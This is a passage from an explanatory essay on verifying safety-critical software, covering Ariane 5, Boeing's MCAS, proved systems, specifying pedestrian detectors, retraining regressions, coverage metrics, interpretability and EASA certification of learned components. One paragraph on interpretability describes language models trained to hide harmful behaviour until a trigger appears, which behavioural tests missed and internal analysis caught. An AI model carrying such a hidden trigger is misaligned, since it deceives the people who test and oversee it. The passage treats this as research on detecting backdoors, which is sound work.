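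The specification said that a unit should shut down its processor after any exception (an error that the program detects while running). That makes sense for a random hardware fault, since the backup takes over. Here the backup ran the same software and shut down too, so the rocket lost two physically sound units. The supplier, in the board's words, "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements. Ariane 5 did not need the routine after lift-off. Earlier models had kept it running for a while so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could restart quickly, as happened once, in 1989.

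A SPARK-style proof would have failed at the unprotected conversion until the developers specified an upper limit for the value. They could have taken that limit from Ariane 4, and the proof would have succeeded. But the contract would then have included the limit as a precondition, which Ariane 5's engineers could have compared with their own trajectory. The board similarly recommended that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of its operating limits, which it thought would have exposed the mismatch. Contracts can therefore help with faulty assumptions as well as faulty code, provided that somebody rechecks them when the software's surroundings change.

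Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, a flight control software function that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), false readings from a single sensor activated it. When the pilots countered with the trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so repeated commands moved it further than the crew could counter with the elevator alone.

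MCAS carried out the control law that Boeing had designed. The revised version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control. All three are changes to what the software is supposed to do. The FAA also found one departure from the design, which verification could have caught. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors should have been standard on every aircraft, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

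The safety of MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots' reaction time, just as the safety of the emergency brake depends on an assumption about deceleration. Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that the assumptions about crew response were incorrect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and then, during development, modified it for high angles of attack at low speed. The review's chairman warned that compliance with every applicable regulation does not necessarily ensure safety. According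 to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, both Boeing and the FAA had concluded that the aircraft's certification complied.

### Where the bugs in verified systems lay

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that, unlike Ariane 5 and MCAS, had machine-checked proofs. Each system runs a service on several computers that must stay consistent when messages arrive late or a computer crashes. The researchers read the code, fed it faulty network traffic and files, and found 16 bugs.

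| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol code | 0 | |
| Unproved code connecting it to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected a whole request from one network read, and crashed when only part arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could make the system carry out a request twice |

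They had looked specifically for errors in the proved protocols for more than eight months. Unverified systems of the same kind have many such errors, so the proofs had accomplished a good deal. The 16 bugs were in the parts where proved code met something else, which typically amount to a few hundred lines. One system's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but the system's connecting code used a method of sending messages that can lose or repeat them. As with the wet road, the proof relied on an assumption that was false in practice. The three systems were research prototypes and the numbers are small, but the pattern recurs in CompCert, the proved C compiler. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports no bugs in the compiler's verified parts. Most of the bugs found were in the unproved last stage, which prints the machine instructions.

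Unproved connecting code can at least be tested, and Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Errors in a specification are harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found non-trivial bugs in the specifications of a library from Amazon's cloud business, even though those specifications had already gone through code review and coverage checks. Some of the bugs had been there for years. Some specifications were vacuous, meaning that they held trivially. For example, if the braking function's precondition required a speed both below 0 and above 5,000, no input would satisfy it, and a function that never brakes would pass the proof.

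### What a pedestrian looks like to a camera

Nobody has written a complete specification for the module that detects pedestrians. This is a more basic problem than the wet road, where an engineer who discovers it can write down a better number. Rueß and Burton call a discrepancy between the intended function and the specified one a semantic gap. They attribute it to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody can specify.

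The requirement that Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK's recogniser has this gap, because it sets an exact four-second threshold but does not define "pedestrians". The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the University of York method that SMIRK's developers followed, gives an example in which the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. This limit is also exact, but applying it requires somebody to identify the person first.

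Salay and Czarnecki (2018) try to define a pedestrian in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian. But this rule misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a sign. A condition that every pedestrian meets, such as being less than 8 feet tall, also admits dogs and dustbins. Adding exceptions does not complete the definition, because a program that receives pixels also needs definitions of words like "leg" and "torso". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Developers get around it by using labelled examples instead of a definition.

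Rueß and Burton suggest deriving a specification for perception by working backwards from the controller, as Dijkstra did from a program's postcondition:

$$\forall x \in S:\ \text{perception}(x) \in wp(\text{controller})(S)$$

Here *S* is the set of safe situations, and *wp*(controller)(*S*) contains the descriptions of the surroundings from which the controller will keep the car safe. For the braking function at 15 m/s on a dry road, the worst case left 1.25 metres to spare, so perception may overstate the gap by at most 1.25 metres. The controller's designer can use that limit. But applying it to an image means comparing the reported gap with the real one, which requires knowing whether a pedestrian is there and how far away. A person can find that out for one street by looking and measuring, but nobody can yet write a rule that determines it for all possible images.

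All of this would hold without neural networks. Rueß and Burton separate difficulties that come from the task from those that come from a particular technique, and they attribute the semantic gap to the task. If a programmer wrote the detector by hand in SPARK, they could prove that it never divides by zero, but they would have no postcondition defining which images contain pedestrians. Conversely, a network that replaced the deciding module would have a complete specification, because the stopping-distance formula gives the right answer for every speed and gap.

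Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, remain usable when software lacks a specification or a readable implementation. They gave more weight to the highly recommended methods. A developer with readable code but no specification can still use about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. A developer with a specification but an unreadable implementation can use 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, and making it readable would not supply the specification.

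Developers in industry have adapted by specifying less. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) struggled to set requirements for a whole perception system and relied on high-level measures such as safety and comfort. One engineer called these measures "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

A developer can sometimes avoid using an undefined word such as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can be specified precisely and programmed conventionally with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and that a car which avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. They accept that this fails if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. For an emergency brake, the approach can fail even without such a choice. Rueß and Burton mention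 manhole covers that produce false radar reflections, and the US rule includes a test that a car fails if it brakes hard for a steel plate lying on the road. A brake that stopped for everything its radar detected could fail that test, so its developer would have to specify which obstacles matter.

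## Can a trained network be checked part by part?

An engineer can examine each module of the modular brake separately, but the single network is not divided into modules. Training that corrects one of its outputs usually changes others, and the formula for gradient descent gives the size of those changes.

### How one correction changes other outputs

Write *f*(*x*) for the network's output at input *x*, and *t* for the target. If the loss is half the squared error, one training step on *x* changes the parameters by

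$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\bigl(t - f(x)\bigr)\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here η is again the step size, and ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient of the output itself, not of the loss. If the step is small, the output at another input *x*′ changes by roughly the dot product of Δθ and ∇*f*(*x*′), which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Substituting gives

$$f_{\text{new}}(x') - f_{\text{old}}(x') \approx \eta\,\bigl(t - f(x)\bigr)\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

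The change is the step size times the error times the dot product of the two gradients.

Suppose a network has two parameters, *w* = (0.5, 0.5), and outputs *w*·*x*. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is the input itself, so the formula is exact. The output at (1, 1) is 1 but should be 2, and the output at (1, 0) is 0.5, which is correct. One training step of size 0.25 on (1, 1) raises both parameters to 0.75. The output at (1, 1) rises to 1.5, halfway to its target, but the output at (1, 0) rises to 0.75 and is now wrong. The output at (1, −1) stays at 0 because the dot product of (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero.

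The developer can add (1, 0) to the training set and continue training until both outputs are right, at *w* = (0.5, 1.5). But this triples the output at (0, 1), from 0.5 to 1.5. If 0.5 was the correct value there, no values of the two parameters give the correct output for all three inputs. A larger network could fit all three, but only if the developer thought to include (0, 1) in the training set.

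The same coupling makes training useful. In a lookup table with a separate parameter for every input, the dot product between any two inputs would be zero. Every repair would be local, but the table would learn nothing about images outside its training set. A pedestrian detector has to recognise people it has never seen, so its developer can't simply remove the coupling.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, measured the effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9, while its answer for a 0 hardly changed. The effect was usually strongest between inputs that people see as similar. A developer who adds pictures of cyclists at dusk should therefore retest pedestrians at dusk first, but should still retest the other cases because the pattern does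 not always hold.

For a single training step, a developer can calculate the dot product of the gradients for any two inputs. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes it as the main driver of how a network's outputs change. But over a whole training run, the gradients change along with the parameters. Some theories hold the kernel fixed, which makes the run much easier to calculate. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that what happens inside the network then has no effect on the result, which "cannot be the crux of deep learning". In practice, the developer has to retrain the network and test it again.

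### Cases that a retrained model loses

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one classifier with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of all images, or about one in fifteen of the images the first classifier got right. Recompiling unchanged source code does not normally cause this.

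*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in five updates of openly available language models, using six tests. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test. The negative flips, which are previously correct answers that the new model got wrong, ranged from 2.6% to 55.2% of all previously correct answers. The table gives one test for each update.

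| Update | Test | Correct before | Lost | Share lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | +3.1 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Short programs | 248 | 29 | 11.7% | +8.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder mathematics | 1,139 | 228 | 20.0% | +23.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice questions | 880 | 217 | 24.7% | +14.2 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics | 449 | 248 | 55.2% | +1.8 |

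The highest rate comes from a model that had solved only 449 of up to 5,000 problems, some perhaps by luck, and the lowest from one that had solved about nine in ten. Each update replaced the whole model, so a short training run to repair a single fault would probably disturb fewer cases. None of these models drives a car, but the results show that a better average is poor evidence that a particular case still works. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found flip rates above 60% in some language-model updates, with more flips where the new model improved less.

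Adding a new category can also cause flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains that new categories can shrink the margins between existing ones, so even confident, correct answers can change. If a developer trains the brake's detector to distinguish scooter riders from pedestrians, the new version could fail to recognise some pedestrians that the old one recognised easily.

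Developers can reduce negative flips, the cases a new model gets wrong that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model had right. In a test with a smaller classifier, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% of all images to 2.35%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced the rate to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. They found no warning signal that worked for every task, and only one of their three trials showed a clear net gain.

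The obvious safeguard is a regression test, in which the developer reruns a stored set of cases after every change. This finds flips among those cases, but *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that it can miss a loss of robustness. The new model may classify a stored image correctly but fail on a slightly altered copy that the old model handled.

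### Neurons, requirements and test coverage

Training doesn't produce the links between requirements and code that DO-178C calls for, because it adjusts parameters to improve the output without assigning functions to individual neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Some neurons respond to something recognisable, such as an edge in an image or a bracket in a text. But a network can also spread one concept over several neurons. Researchers already knew this in the 1980s, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings.

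Cheng and colleagues proposed tracing neurons to features instead, by identifying the conditions that activate each neuron. In their motorway study, they found that existing techniques could only partly do this.

They also found that MC/DC, a structural coverage criterion, was either trivial or almost intractable. If every neuron applies a smooth function such as the arctangent, the program has no branches and a single test is enough. If each neuron passes on its sum only when the sum is positive, every neuron contains a branch, and the number of on-off combinations can double with each neuron. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

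MC/DC, taken literally, doesn't require testing every combination of branches, which would indeed be intractable. Each neuron's branch has a single condition, so the tests need only switch every neuron on at least once and off at least once. This is usually easy to achieve and is close to neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that at least one test activates. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage. Such coverage is very weak evidence that a detector will work across the millions of different street scenes it must handle.

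Researchers have since devised stricter measures, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews six structural ones. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into intervals and requires a test in each. But tests with higher coverage do not reliably find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven measures in 210 configurations and concluded that they were not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reached the same conclusion about structural measures, but found that measures of how unusual a test input is compared with the training data tracked test effectiveness for more than half of the nine model and data pairs studied. The 2021 study also included measures of this kind, so the evidence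 for them is mixed.

Coverage works better for ordinary programs because a fault in a line of code stays hidden until a test runs that line. In a network, a test on a single image runs most of the arithmetic. A fault lies in the combined values of many parameters, and a test can use all of them without producing a wrong output.

### Boiten's argument

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent 20 years in formal methods, draws a strong conclusion from all this. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024), Boiten argues that current AI systems based on large neural networks have no place in serious applications. The argument runs as follows:

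- Engineers manage large systems through compositionality, which means that they can understand the whole from what its parts do and how the parts fit together.
- A large network has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to its function, even though each neuron follows an exact formula.
- Engineers therefore can't develop, verify or reuse parts of it separately, and have no intermediate descriptions from which to develop it in steps.
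- They can only test the finished system. They can try very few of the possible inputs, they have no meaningful measure of coverage, and repairs by retraining are not local.
- Professional responsibility therefore requires them to avoid such systems in any serious application.

The starting point is sound, though conventional software also falls short of it. Boiten notes that software engineering has had less success with resource use and security, which tend to depend on the whole system, as timing did on SHOLIS.

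The claim about internal structure is too strong. Researchers have found recognisable features and mechanisms inside networks, although engineers cannot yet rely on them as they rely on modules. Boiten adds that the entire system takes part in every computation, which is not true of mixture-of-experts networks. In these, a router selects a few of many smaller networks, called experts, for each input. But training determines what each expert does. According to Barez and colleagues, these networks are also harder to analyse because a change in one layer can alter which experts later layers select.

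Boiten is right that nobody can develop the parameters of one network separately. This objection is weaker against a system built from several networks, or from networks and ordinary code. Testing is also not the only way to examine a finished network. The solver that Cheng and colleagues used, for example, covered a whole range of inputs at once. Boiten's complaint that one correct answer does not guarantee the same answer next time applies to chatbots that choose words partly at random, but much less to a frozen detector.

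Developers run regression tests on neural networks all the time, although Boiten also says that this is "not possible". But they lack an advantage of modular code, where a programmer can change the deciding module without anyone having to prove the detector again, as long as the module's contract stays the same. After a network is retrained, nobody can say in advance which of its old results still hold, so every test result is out of date.

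Even if the other premises were all true, the conclusion would also require that only verification by parts can justify a serious use. Boiten allows exceptions, accepting networks as components "in limited scopes" where engineers can reliably detect and manage their errors, and for tasks such as weather prediction, where users expect probabilities. A pedestrian detector inside an otherwise specified brake might qualify if other parts of the car could detect its errors. The argument is much stronger against a single large network that controls the brakes with nothing to check it.

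### Dividing the work between networks

Boiten would like to see compositional approaches to neural networks. The simplest is to train several smaller networks separately. If one network finds pedestrians and another estimates their distance, and they share no parameters, retraining the first cannot change the second's output for a given input. Engineers can also describe each network's interface in ordinary terms, such as a distance in metres, and test each network by itself.

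Retraining the first network can still change the inputs that the second receives. In *Software Engineering vs Machine Learning Concepts*, Mineiro warns that improving one learned component can make the whole system worse, because later components have adapted to its old pattern of errors.

Suppose the old distance network always reported 2 metres too little, and the next module learned to add 2 metres. A new distance network has no error on average, but the next module still adds 2 metres, so the distance is now overstated by 2 metres on average. At 15 m/s, the braking function from the earlier proof can tolerate an overstatement of only 1.25 metres in the worst case. The car is then 0.75 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h. A contract that limited the error at each interface would have exposed the mismatch, but for a learned module the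 developer can usually support such a contract only with test statistics.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found a similar dependence when they replaced the language model in a system that grades search results. Whether the new model improved the results depended on the grading procedure. When they moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one set of documents fell from 56% to 36% under one procedure and rose from 39% to 45% under another.

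Mineiro prefers to train all the components together where feasible. This lets each adapt to the others' errors, but it also restores the coupling that separate training removed. An intermediate value that began as a distance in metres may drift towards whatever number gives the best brake command. Where joint training is not feasible, Mineiro suggests that each component report its confidence along with its answer. He also advises developers to record which version of a model they depend on and to reassess the system before changing it.

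A developer can also make a single network produce readable intermediate values, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. This helps most if the later layers receive only the list, because an engineer can then feed them invented lists and check the brake commands without any images. The earlier layers then have the separate task of producing a correct list. But the later layers can't use anything the list omits, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone.

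The designer can avoid that loss by passing thousands of internal values to the later layers and producing the list as a side output. The list may then be correct while the brake command is wrong, for reasons that don't appear in the list. It still helps engineers find faults, but it no longer divides the network into parts that they can check separately.

### What interpretability research can establish

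Interpretability researchers try to identify distinct parts in a trained network, although nobody designed it in parts. Industry has wanted networks to be more interpretable for some time. Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* and called better interpretability a crucial need for safety-critical applications.

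One common method is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers record the values inside one layer for many inputs, then train a second, simpler network to rebuild those values from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name each feature based on the inputs that activate it, such as "pedestrian crossing". The name is only a hypothesis, so they suppress or strengthen the feature and check whether the output changes as expected. A circuit is a set of features or neurons that together produce some behaviour.

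Such work can find faults that ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers trained to hide harmful behaviour until a particular trigger appeared. Standard behavioural tests missed the harmful behaviour, but other researchers detected it from the models' internal values. Similarly, if suppressing the "pedestrian crossing" feature in a brake's detector made it miss people it had previously found, the developer would learn that the detector relies on road markings, even if every test image showed people on crossings.

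Showing that a network has no such fault is much harder. Suppose a pedestrian detector has one circuit that responds to legs and another that responds to heads. If researchers switch off everything except the leg circuit and the detector still finds every pedestrian in their test images, they have shown that the leg circuit is sufficient for those images. But when a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector depends on the head circuit, which they have not examined. Barez and colleagues warn against treating a sufficient circuit as a complete one. They also point out that a feature with a convincing name may not play the role its name suggests in the computation.

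Explanations of how a network works can turn out to be incomplete, even for small networks with precisely defined tasks. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained to carry out group operations, such as combining rotations. One team explained the learned method in 2023, and a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. An explanation of a pedestrian detector would be harder to check, because nobody has an exact definition of the detector's task to compare it with.

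A sparse autoencoder adds further uncertainty because it is a separate model that can accurately rebuild a layer's values using a different method from the original network's. The original network may still contain a dangerous circuit even if researchers find none in the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend narrow claims that specify how much of the network researchers examined and with which tools. They conclude that analyzing a network's internals does not provide enough evidence of safety on its own, and that developers should combine it with tests, attacks and, where possible, formal verification.

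*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists interpretability findings as one category of evidence in an assurance case, and asks that evidence be independent, reproducible and representative, among other criteria. It provides only a template, and no published assurance case for a car or an aircraft appears to rest on interpretability findings so far. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that medicine had not yet used this kind of analysis. Most current methods were developed for transformers, the design behind language models. Large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, remain limited.

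Some researchers try to make a network's structure easier to find from the start by training it so that most of its weights are zero and each neuron depends on only a few others. Barez and colleagues think such designs could reduce the need for resource-intensive analysis after training. With fewer connections, a repair would also have fewer ways to affect other outputs, but an engineer would still have to work out what each part does and then write its specification.

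## Can data serve as a specification that regulators accept?

Since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, developers use labelled images to show the wanted behaviour. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, call such a set of examples a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification". An ordinary specification covers every permitted input, while a data set gives the right answer only for the inputs in it:

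$$\text{specification: } f(x) \in A(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in X \qquad\qquad \text{data: } f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the software's output for input *x*, *X* is the set of permitted inputs, *A*(*x*) is the set of acceptable outputs for *x*, and the *n* pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) are the examples.

The examples specify the correct output for only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Even at 128 by 128 pixels, there are about 10 to the power of 118,000 possible colour images. Nearly all are noise, but those a camera might record still far outnumber the images in any data set. A program that memorised the examples and never braked for anything else would match the data perfectly and be useless on the road. Clavière and colleagues add that training would not guarantee a correct network even with a complete specification.

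Developers therefore make a weaker claim about new inputs, namely that the network is right often enough. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a frozen network as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \,:\, f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

A frozen network is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which images it receives. Pr(*x*) is the probability of receiving image *x* in real use, and if these probabilities change, so does the failure probability of an unchanged network.

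### What the developer specifies instead

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog. If 5% of its encounters happen in fog, it misses 2.9% overall, which is within SMIRK's limit of 7%. If half of its encounters happen in fog, the same detector misses 11%. A target like 7% therefore means little until the developer states the operational design domain.

In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to list the parameters of the domain and the range of each. The list can include properties of the sensor, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. A developer may also give the learned component a narrower domain than the system around it, for example by excluding bad weather in which the network performs poorly.

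The data then have to cover that domain. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and in three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They also tagged each image with the requirements it covered, so that a reviewer could count the images for each requirement. One set of 552 images has 228 in fair weather and 48 in snow. Every listed condition occurs in the set, but there are 1,296 possible combinations of conditions, so more than half have no image at all. Some of the missing combinations hardly matter, such as those with snow in San Diego, one of the three airports, where it practically never snows. Others might matter, and counting the images for each condition separately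 would not reveal them.

A data set can cover every condition and still misrepresent how often each one occurs. To estimate a failure probability, the developer needs test images in the same proportions as in real use, or has to weight the results to correct for the difference. For training, however, the developer may prefer many more images of rare conditions than real use would supply.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers made part of its domain small enough to list. They trained it on the runways it would be used on, which they call "healthy overfitting". This approach suits runways because they are fixed, but a car's developer cannot collect images in advance of every pedestrian the car will encounter.

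Wrong labels make the examples wrong. The runway team bought its labels in batches from outside companies, gave the annotators precise instructions and checked a random sample from each batch. Wrong labels also make low failure rates hard to confirm. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test can hardly show that the network fails only once in ten thousand cases, because the wrong labels would outnumber the network's mistakes.

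### From a hazard rate to a detection rate

The performance target should follow from the harm a wrong output can cause. Pai derives one for an emergency brake on an aircraft. When a network detects a no-entry sign during taxiing, the system alerts the crew. The pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

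An engineer then divides this allowance among the parts that could cause the failure, using a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine to cause other failures). Pai uses an earlier analysis that allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs missed by the network. The aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The network gets several chances to see each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The maximum distance for detection is 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. That is enough for twelve images at ten per second. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve, so the alert fails if the network misses seven or more. If each image is a separate trial with miss probability *p*,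 then

$$P(\text{no alert}) = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

| Share of images missed | Probability of no alert | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 times lower |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 times lower |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ | about 20 times higher |

Pai allows the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, so it must find the sign in at least 90%. A developer can test a network against this requirement, and an auditor can trace the requirement back to the rule about minor failures.

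The formula's weak point is its assumption that the trials are independent. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show nearly the same scene, and a network that misses a dirty sign in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network finds a given sign in all twelve images or in none, a 10% miss rate means a 10% chance of no alert, 500 times the limit. The formula also gives implausible results for stricter limits, since a limit a million times lower would reduce the permitted miss rate only from 12.4% to about 1.6%.

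Pai accepts that the images are not independent but replies that the formula serves only to set requirements, which the developer must verify with realistic sequences of images. This is a fair defence of the limit for a whole sequence, which comes directly from the fault tree. But it leaves the 90% figure as a design aid, because a network can meet that figure and still fail the limit for a sequence. Pai also leaves out false alarms and notes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Pai's most cautious formula requires at least 26,393 independent images to check the miss rate to the chosen precision.

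### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The developer must show that it found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained component performs well enough on new and slightly disturbed inputs. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper applies this to systems that assist people or work alongside them. The early steps below come from the concept paper. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise most of the later ones in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

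1. **Plan.** The developer describes how it will carry out each step and how the work fits in with the conventional development of the rest of the system.
2. **Set requirements.** These cover safety, security, function and operation, together with the operational design domain. The developer also states requirements for the data, including accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness. Specialists review the parameters of the domain and their ranges.
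3. **Manage the data.** The developer collects, labels and prepares the data, and checks them against the requirements. It divides them into a training set, a validation set for making choices during development and a test set for the final check.
4. **Prepare the training.** The developer chooses the type of network and the measures of performance, and records the hardware and software it trains on.
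5. **Train and verify the model.** The developer tests the trained model on data it has not used before. It must also put a number on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on its training data, and show that small disturbances do not upset it.
6. **Turn the model into aircraft software.** Training usually runs on large computers, and the aircraft's computer is much smaller. The developer documents each conversion and shows that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour.
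7. **Verify the installed component.** The developer tests the component against its requirements on the intended hardware. It also arranges to record data in operation, for monitoring and for accident investigators.

EASA draws the process as a W, which adds a second V for learning to the V of conventional development. In the conventional V, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The second V lets developers find a poor model before they spend effort installing it. In practice, developers repeat parts of the W many times.

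The hardest demand, in step 5, is for a statistical bound on the model's performance with new inputs. Such a bound holds only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the data, and for large networks it is often too loose to be useful. EASA set up a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods. The agency also asks for explanations of how the model produces its outputs, but where full insight is impossible, it expects other safety measures to compensate.

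EASA requires the test set to be strictly separate from the training and validation sets for critical components, but may accept some overlap for less critical ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A and B, the two most critical levels in DO-178C. Developers also may not assign a learned component a lower level on the grounds that it is only one part of a larger system.

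### An airport-sign network at two software levels

The airport-sign system began as a smaller project to test how far a learned component could meet the existing DO-178C standard. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a version that reads signs aloud to the pilot. Because the pilot can still see the signs, a failure has only a minor effect, so the software belongs at level D, the lowest level for software that affects safety.

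The team trained a standard object-detection network on images from a flight simulator because they found no public collection of airport signs. The final set had 500 simulated images, with 30% set aside for testing. They added about 50 real images, mostly frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. They arbitrarily required the network to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% in the combined test set.

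DO-178C lists eleven development and verification objectives for level D. The team treated the written requirements and the training images together as the software's high-level requirements, so the data was part of the specification.

| Objectives for level D | How the team dealt with them |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Written requirements plus training images |
| They are accurate, consistent and traceable to the system's requirements | Peer review of the text and images |
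| The program meets them | Tests on a PC with simulated and real images |
| The program copes with abnormal inputs | Tests with bad light, poor visibility and text that is not on a sign |
| Tests cover every requirement | Reviewers checked that each requirement had test images |
| Software architecture, loading and compatibility with the aircraft's computer | Left out, since conventional methods apply |

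Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a learned component can meet all the objectives required at level D. This is plausible, because those objectives mostly concern what the software does as a whole and barely cover its internals. However, the study was a demonstration, and no authority certified the system.

Level C adds objectives for the software's internal design. The developer must write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, trace them to the high-level requirements, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A trained network has no low-level requirements of this kind, and code coverage shows little about the network.

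In 2023 the team studied a level C version, which warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a sign it should not pass. It uses two networks with different designs, programming languages and developers, each trained on images from a different simulator. A monitor compares their outputs and blocks them if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their estimates of its position are too far apart. The team argues that in this arrangement each network needs to meet only level D.

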